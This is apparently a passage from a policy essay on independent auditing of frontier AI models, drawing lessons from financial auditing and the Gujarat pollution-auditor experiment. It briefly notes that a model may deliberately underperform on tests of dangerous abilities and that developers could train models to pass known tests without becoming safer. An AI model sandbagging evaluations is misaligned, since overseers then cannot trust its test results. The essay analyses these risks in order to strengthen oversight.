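| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
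| 2, moderate | Some view of the model's workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | All models in full, training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Several years, several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

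A level 1 auditor would run its own tests on the model that scored 40 per cent on a biological weapons test, below the 60 per cent limit in its developer's safety framework. The auditor would also read the developer's account of its safeguards, but would take most of the developer's statements on trust. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was one of the first audits at this level.

A level 2 auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, check that the tested model was the one on sale, and read the records of the release decision. It could discover that the company had run a test five times and published the lowest score. It would still assume that its samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving it.

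At level 3, the auditor could look for other models with worse scores. It would also compare the company's total computing power with the work the company reported, so that a large secret training run would show up as a gap between the two. At level 4, the audit should work even if the company had tampered with its own records. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms treaty verification and think it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

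They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These are sensible starting points given cost and feasibility, but neither level is designed to catch a determined fraud. Philip Musica's forged letters and invoices would probably have satisfied a level 2 auditor, who also assumes the client is honest.

The proposal borrows much of its structure from financial auditing. A developer's published report on a model takes the place of the accounts, and the developer's safety measures take the place of internal controls. An auditor would state the scope of the work and the level of assurance, and would draw unfavourable conclusions if the developer refused access without good reason. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors.

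Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when an auditor gets most of its revenue from a few large clients, but Enron supplied only about 0.5 per cent of Arthur Andersen's revenue. They discuss a cap of 10 or 15 per cent on revenue from any one client, which would not have affected Andersen. The partner in charge of the audit was the one who depended on Enron, so an AI audit firm would also need rules about how it pays and promotes the people who run each audit.

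The proposal has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. All three organizations could gain work or influence if audits became normal. Not every author endorsed every claim.

### Access on the developer's terms

AI evaluators, like the auditors of 1933, see what the company agrees to show them. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers limiting evaluators' access to model details and giving them very little time for tests.

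In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. This could give outsiders a much better view, but there are already disagreements over what the evaluators may publish.

Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in a trade publication, argues that current secrecy would force an accountant to decline to give any opinion. Developers keep their models' internal parameters and training records private, and an auditor can't vouch for a result without examining the records behind it. Accountants would gain a large new market if lawmakers agreed with the article. It also overstates the problem, because although secrecy prevents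 a general opinion that a model is safe, an auditor could still confirm that a company ran a particular test and followed its own rule about the score.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest discouraging secrecy by having an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access and letting the evaluator publish a finding of insufficient evidence. A company would then be unable to get a favourable report by refusing access. This is stronger than the SEC's 1941 rule, which made auditors disclose the steps they had omitted but gave them nobody to appeal to.

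### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Almost every audited company pays its own auditor, so financial history has few tests of whether another arrangement would work better. The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, its high court required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times, measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator.

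The scheme had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

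Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
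- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, often by only a small margin. Under the new one, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new system. Their honesty evidently depended on the system and not just on their character.

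Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the 0.21 difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

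The experiment is strong evidence against the client-pays model as Gujarat ran it, but it does not show that central payment alone would have worked, because the researchers tested the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since without repeat measurements a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a better report, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped too, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

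The results also cast doubt on whether requiring companies to change auditors periodically prevents false reports. Gujarat had such a requirement, and its auditors still filed false reports, perhaps because the next client wanted a lenient auditor as much as the last one had. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress in 2002 that US public companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

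Gujarat resembles frontier AI more closely than the stock market does in one important respect. The people exposed to the pollution did not buy the audits, and the plants that bought them had no use for accurate ones. A company in the 1920s wanted a certificate that investors would believe, while a Gujarat plant wanted a document that satisfied the regulator, so auditors there competed on price. BF Borgers found customers among small American companies in much the same way.

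Other parts of the result apply less well to frontier AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and compare the number with a legal limit. Another evaluator could repeat many tests on a stored copy of a model, but it would be much harder to repeat a judgement about whether managers took safety seriously. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. The White House accord has six signatories and there are only a few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would offer little choice and might send a biology specialist to audit a company whose main problem was cybersecurity.

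The repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. If an auditor ran 50 tests on a model, an oversight body could choose ten at random and pay another evaluator to repeat them. This would work even if the developer still paid the first auditor, though less well than the full package.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They do not choose among these because there is so little evidence. They still wanted progress on replacing the current model by the end of 2026. The White House accord instead leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

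### Lawsuits and inspectors

Section 11 of the 1933 act made careless auditors liable to investors who had never hired them. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would do nearly the opposite for AI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would license organisations to assess frontier models twice a year and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An evaluator would then owe nothing to people harmed by its carelessness.

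The argument for protecting evaluators from liability is much like Cardozo's in *Ultramares*. Evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine, and a single accident could leave one liable for many times what it could pay. Brundage and colleagues fear that, without protection, evaluators would refuse to examine the riskiest models, which most need examining. They favour protecting auditors who follow good practice, provided that the law holds at least one of the developer and the auditor responsible.

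Congress solved this problem for securities partly by capping an investor's recovery at the share's original offering price. A cyberattack has no offering price, so lawmakers would have to choose another limit, such as ten times the audit fee. That would leave most victims largely uncompensated by the auditor, but it would still give the auditor a reason to be careful. Complete immunity would remove that reason, and the draft bill shields auditors from far too much liability.

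Inspections could partly make up for weak liability, since PCAOB inspections seem to make auditors more careful. A similar body for AI could also reward good work by making it visible, but none exists yet. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official recognition as AI verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require developers to use these verifiers. A companion law makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029.

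The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. Licensing controls who enters the business, but the BF Borgers case shows that a regulator also has to remove bad auditors quickly.

### Past figures and future behaviour

Accounts mostly record transactions that have already happened, so an auditor can check last December's cash balance with the bank. A safety claim predicts what a model will do, including what hackers will get it to do next year, and no third party has a record of that yet.

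The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. George O. May told Congress that profits depend partly on estimates, and auditors must also assess whether a company can survive the next year. In these cases they vouch, without promising that the forecast will come true, that the company had reasonable grounds for it and described it fairly.

An AI auditor could give a similar opinion, but with weaker support. A film studio learns within a few years whether a film earned the expected rentals, and can improve its next estimate. Catastrophic AI failures may be so rare that years without one are little evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues also note that a model could behave worse than anything an evaluator finds, and that it may deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An auditor can therefore be much more confident that a developer ran its tests honestly than that its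 model is safe.

### Annual audits of models that change within months

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that developers were releasing major models about every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would cover only about one release in three. A developer can also change a model's behaviour between releases by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter.

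Accounting Today calls this objection "a deflection", because a bank's auditors check whether the system that produces its transactions is reliable, rather than examining millions of transactions. This reply works well for controls that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but less well for tests of the models themselves. A company can follow its approval process perfectly and still rely on a test that last month's improvements to the models have made useless.

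Gomez and colleagues divide audit work by how quickly its findings go out of date. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards. Findings about surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer, and findings about governance last longest. A developer could therefore have its governance audited once a year and its models checked far more often.

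They would give much of this work to an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could consist of employees, outside specialists or both. Employees already work inside the company's security barriers, so they can check sensitive systems more often and with less risk of leaks. The board would approve the audit plan, and the team would have access to documents, staff, incident records and technical systems. Such a team would also help companies that signed the European code of practice, which requires them to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management works.

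It matters whom internal auditors report to. WorldCom's reported largely to the executive whose false entries they uncovered. A board can protect its internal auditors, but it can also ignore them. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders, which is right, because the company employs them and they need not publish what they find. Internal audit would work best as a source of evidence that an outside auditor could test.

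Some outside auditors have begun to shorten the cycle. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article about the White House accord, describes a joint product from the accountants' institute and the AI insurance firm AIUC that combines a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in such products.

### Weak tests and clean reports

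Rules written early can preserve bad habits. The bankers' bulletin of 1917 made it optional for auditors to write to a company's customers, and in 1938 auditors still often skipped this step. A law that named today's most popular AI tests could similarly preserve bad testing habits. Once developers knew which tests counted, they could also train models to do well on them without making the models safer.

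Brundage and colleagues argue that rules should fix the aims of an audit and let auditors choose and update the tests, some of which they would keep secret. But flexible rules make it easier for a developer to shop around for an undemanding auditor, and they leave readers unable to compare results. The best compromise is probably to standardise the parts that change slowly, by requiring the auditor to choose the tests, name any restrictions on its access and keep its working papers. These requirements would be as useful in five years as they are now.

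A favourable report could also persuade people that a model is safer than it is. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. This is a version of the "expectation gap" that the Cohen Commission found in financial auditing. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system and one use. A model that is safe enough to draft emails may still be a poor choice for screening job applicants.

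Careful wording will help specialists more than the public, who will mostly hear that a company passed. The danger grows if a report has legal force. Connecticut is testing a programme that lets companies use a passed assessment as supporting evidence in civil cases. This resembles the protection that an auditor's certificate gave directors under the 1933 act, but that act made the auditor liable in return. A clean report should not reduce a developer's responsibility unless somebody else takes on a share of it.

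### Who gains from a mandate

Large companies can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than small ones. The cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would cost $300,000, which is 6 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up with $5 million in sales and 0.06 per cent for a company with $500 million. Illinois avoids this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but a small company could train a very capable model before selling much, so revenue is a crude guide to danger.

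Established companies may also shape what auditors look for. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the current focus on catastrophes, which they think gives developers too much control over the agenda and neglects common harms, such as those from a bad hiring tool. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cost $1 billion. Kalkar and colleagues' own organisations work in AI evaluation and would benefit from a broader market, but the criticism is fair. Audits can also help newcomers, because companies without a reputation gain the most from having an outsider vouch for them.

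People who oppose mandates do not necessarily oppose audits. Londono of the Cato Institute, for example, welcomed the voluntary White House accord. A voluntary system lets companies try different auditors and methods before lawmakers decide which ones to require. It also avoids a rush of business for firms that can sign an audit report without being able to test a model.

Advocates reply that careful companies would pay for voluntary audits while careless ones skipped them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a mandate could burden developers without improving safety enough to justify it. As a middle course, they suggest using government purchasing, so that a health or defence agency could require an audit at a particular level before it bought a model. Unlike the Gujarat plants, the agency would have its own reason to want an accurate report, and it could reject a poor one. However,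 it could not require an audit from a developer that did not want its business.
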